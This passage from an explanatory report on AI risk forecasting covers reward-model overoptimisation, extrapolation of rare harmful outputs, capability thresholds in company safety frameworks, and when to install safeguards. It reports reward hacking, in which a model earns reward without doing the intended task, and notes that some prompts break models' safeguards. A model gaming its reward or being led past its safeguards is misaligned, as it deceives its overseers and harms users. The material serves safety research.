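σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. At first the limit rises as √K, which is the distance d, so it matches the early part of the 2022 curves. The limit stops rising once K reaches the logarithm of the amount of data, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 units of divergence. The theorem limits the best achievable reward but does not describe how fast the reward falls if a developer increases K too far.

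Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) fit the highest reward with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M. With noisy preferences, log M fit slightly better. For the larger reward models, √(log M) had a clearer advantage. If the two formulas agree at both ends of the data, multiplying the data by another 1,000 adds 0.85 times the measured gain according to √(log M) and 1.11 times according to log M. That difference is modest for such a long extrapolation, and a developer could reasonably ignore it.

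The larger uncertainty is whether true reward must eventually decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or fall and then recover. For example, a reward model that scores every answer one point too high does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

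The shape depends on errors among the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated that a reward model with errors there can look acceptable at small KL divergences and then fail badly at larger ones, while one that ranks only the top 10% correctly can do nearly as well as a perfect one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if very large errors are rare enough, loosening the limit on KL divergence can make true reward as high as desired. If such errors are more common, a model can get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to fall into the first, safer case.

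Measurements at small distances contain few of these extreme answers, so they provide little evidence about which case applies. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) predicts the curve before any optimisation, but only for small KL divergences. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system causes catastrophe by maximising almost any imperfect reward, although a less capable one can still do better than the present baseline. Their theory also predicts early improvement, so seeing it is not evidence against a later collapse.

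### Rare harmful behaviour in a large deployment

A safety test may use a thousand queries, while a popular model receives billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. A single safe answer says little about how close the model came to a harmful one. They therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour if someone asks it repeatedly. The forecast then works as follows:

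1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
2. Take the ten highest scores among the m test queries. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score above the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, log S = a·ψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. In terms of probabilities, the line means that −log p for the riskiest of n queries falls as a power law in n.

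The rival forecast assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution, so −log p is log-normal. It estimates the mean and standard deviation from every test query, then calculates the highest score to expect among n queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁵. The table shows how a straight tail and a normal tail through those two points extrapolate.

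| One query in | p with a straight tail | p with a normal tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 6% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 15% |

The gap is much larger for the frequency of dangerous queries, those with a p above 10%. They make up one in 2.7 million queries under the straight tail and one in about 170 million under the normal one. In a deployment of ten billion queries, that is about 3,800 dangerous queries under the straight tail and about 58 under the normal one.

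Jones and colleagues compared the two methods on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a prediction was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity predicted | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
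| Highest p among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the log-normal, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. It predicted the highest p to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The direction of the errors also matters for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

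The log-normal method gives misleading estimates because they are dominated by ordinary queries, while the risk comes from unusual ones. Its error in estimating the share of dangerous queries rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, perhaps partly because the larger tests left only rarer behaviour to predict.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) distinguishes three weaknesses of the Gumbel-tail method. First, the line is fitted to only ten scores, so it is noisy, which on average makes the forecast somewhat too high. Second, the true tail may curve. A normal tail makes the forecast too high, as in the example above, and a tail heavier than the line implies makes it too low. Third, the test may lack a whole kind of query, which a line fitted to the other queries cannot predict. If one prompt in 100 million reliably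 breaks a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

In their own tests, Jones and colleagues also extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the number of test queries, and assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the test. Other methods extrapolate less. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) improved the estimate for each query before applying extreme value theory, but its test of unseen queries used 30% of a dataset to predict the other 70%, an extension of only 2.3 times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language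 Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment avoids some of the problem by using realistic prompts, but loses resolution when events are rare enough.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its risk fits the formula better. During training, they repeatedly forecast the risk of a large set of inputs from a small one, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and lowered the worst risk. A gentler version improved the forecasts on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, so they recommend also checking the trained model with other measurements.

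### What safety frameworks extrapolate

AI companies publish frameworks describing what they will do when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Most of these frameworks do not name a formula for progress, but they still rely on some assumption about how ability changes between assessments.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes this margin too small, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. This approach assumes that progress will continue at about its recent rate until the next assessment. That is a much weaker assumption than predicting a date years ahead would require, but a sudden acceleration could still take a model to a critical level before it is reassessed.

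Anthropic's earlier policy measured the gap in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with gains in how efficiently developers use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning triggered full testing. An older version called for a sixfold margin. But the update log for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company admitted its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin and its techniques could not predict it confidently. The company relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The October 2024 update also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

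Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic put into effect in July 2026, depends more directly on a forecast. One way to cross its threshold for automated AI research is for progress to run at twice the rate expected without major AI contributions, and at twice the fastest sustained rate on record. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so double the rate means a factor of 81. The example treats normal progress as exponential. If progress would have accelerated anyway, say to a factor of 14, the same rule would require a factor of about 195. Growth of 81-fold in a year could then cross the threshold under the first baseline but not the second.

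A sixfold margin lasts almost ten months at 9-fold growth a year, but less than five months at 81-fold growth. Anthropic now expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so at the faster rate the margin would run out between reports if they were six months apart.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers, proposes fitting scaling laws to predict how much compute a model would need to exceed a threshold, and sets the thresholds conservatively. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* compares a planned model with similar existing ones. This comparison doesn't require a formula, but it works only if the new model resembles the old ones.

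### One year or four

Suppose a capability is at one eighth of a danger threshold. If recent growth continues, the capability will double every four months and reach the threshold in one year. If growth slows, the next three doublings will take 8, 16 and 24 months, and the capability will reach the threshold in four years. A safeguard takes three months to install. Each year that the safeguard is in place too early does 1 unit of harm, and each year that it is late does 10.

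| When the safeguard is ready | Cost if growth continues | Cost if growth slows | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| After 2.5 years, the average date | 15 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| After 4 years | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Three months after a check finds half the threshold, checking every 3 months | 0 | 1.75 | 0.9 |
| The same, checking every 6 months | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 |

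A forecast range such as "one to four years" is honest and more useful than a single date. It should cover the predictions of several functional forms, not just the prediction envelope of one. But the range alone isn't enough to decide when to act.

Averaging over functional forms works if the average is taken over costs rather than dates. Averaging the dates gives 2.5 years, which costs more than five times as much as acting after one year. If w is the probability that growth continues, each extra year of delay adds 10w to the expected cost and subtracts 1 − w. Among fixed dates, acting after one year is therefore best whenever w is above 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who puts w at 20% should choose the same date as someone who puts it at 90%, despite their different forecasts.

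Planning for the worst plausible form also means acting after one year in this case. This approach needs no exact probabilities, and it limits the loss to 3 units. It would be harder to justify if acting early caused as much loss as acting late, because the probability needed to act early would then be 50% instead of 9%.

**Waiting for a measured trigger.** If growth continues, the capability reaches half the threshold after 8 months. This is detected at a check in month 9, and the safeguard is ready in month 12, just in time. If growth slows, the same rule isn't triggered until month 27. It does better than any fixed date because it uses later information. With checks every six months, this advantage disappears because the warning level wouldn't be detected until month 12.

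Even the three-monthly plan worked only because a check happened to come a month after the capability reached half the threshold. To guarantee enough time, the margin has to cover the whole interval between checks plus the installation time, which is six months here, or 1.5 doublings. The trigger should therefore be at about 35% of the threshold, or about 21% with six-monthly checks. The developer still has to assume a fastest plausible growth rate, but only for the next several months.

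### Where these rules fail

Without a limit on which curves count, planning for the worst case would always justify immediate action, because someone can always draw a curve that fits the data, breaks sharply just after the last measurement and crosses the threshold next week. If acting too late is ten times as harmful as acting too early, such a curve justifies acting now only if its probability is above 9%. If acting too late is 1,000 times as harmful, 0.1% is enough, and the existing measurements cannot show that an unseen break is less likely than that. A rule to plan for the worst plausible case therefore needs a definition of "plausible". A developer could admit only forms that have predicted held-out points well, or estimate how often breaks have occurred in comparable curves, though either test can exclude a real danger.

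Weights can look more objective than they are. When two forms fit almost equally well, the data barely change the odds between them. A log-likelihood advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, which would move one person from 50% to 73% and another from 5% to 12%. The final weights still mostly reflect those initial opinions. In the example, only the second person's decision changes, because 5% is below the 9% cutoff and 12% is above it. Stating the cutoff along with the weights shows readers whether a disagreement about priors affects the decision.

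Triggers depend on an early enough warning, which researchers have found in some cases. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. A measured precursor crossed its threshold about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent and sustained, at around step 164 on average. Developers who check every 20 steps could act on that warning, but they could easily miss it if they checked only every 100. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs and found that the start of hacking depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. Its simulator therefore predicts a distribution of starting times, which developers can use to decide how often to check.

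However, an ability that appears at a sharp break may come without such warning. More frequent checks then only reduce the time before it is detected, so the safeguard has to be ready before the ability appears.

A saturated test causes a similar failure. METR's May 2026 suite had a 16-hour limit, so a trigger at a 100-hour time horizon would have been useless. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) describes the default for such cases in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which was to treat a model as above a threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below, and says Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4. The default protects against a missed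 crossing, but once a test saturates, the default is triggered by the test's limits rather than the model's abilities.
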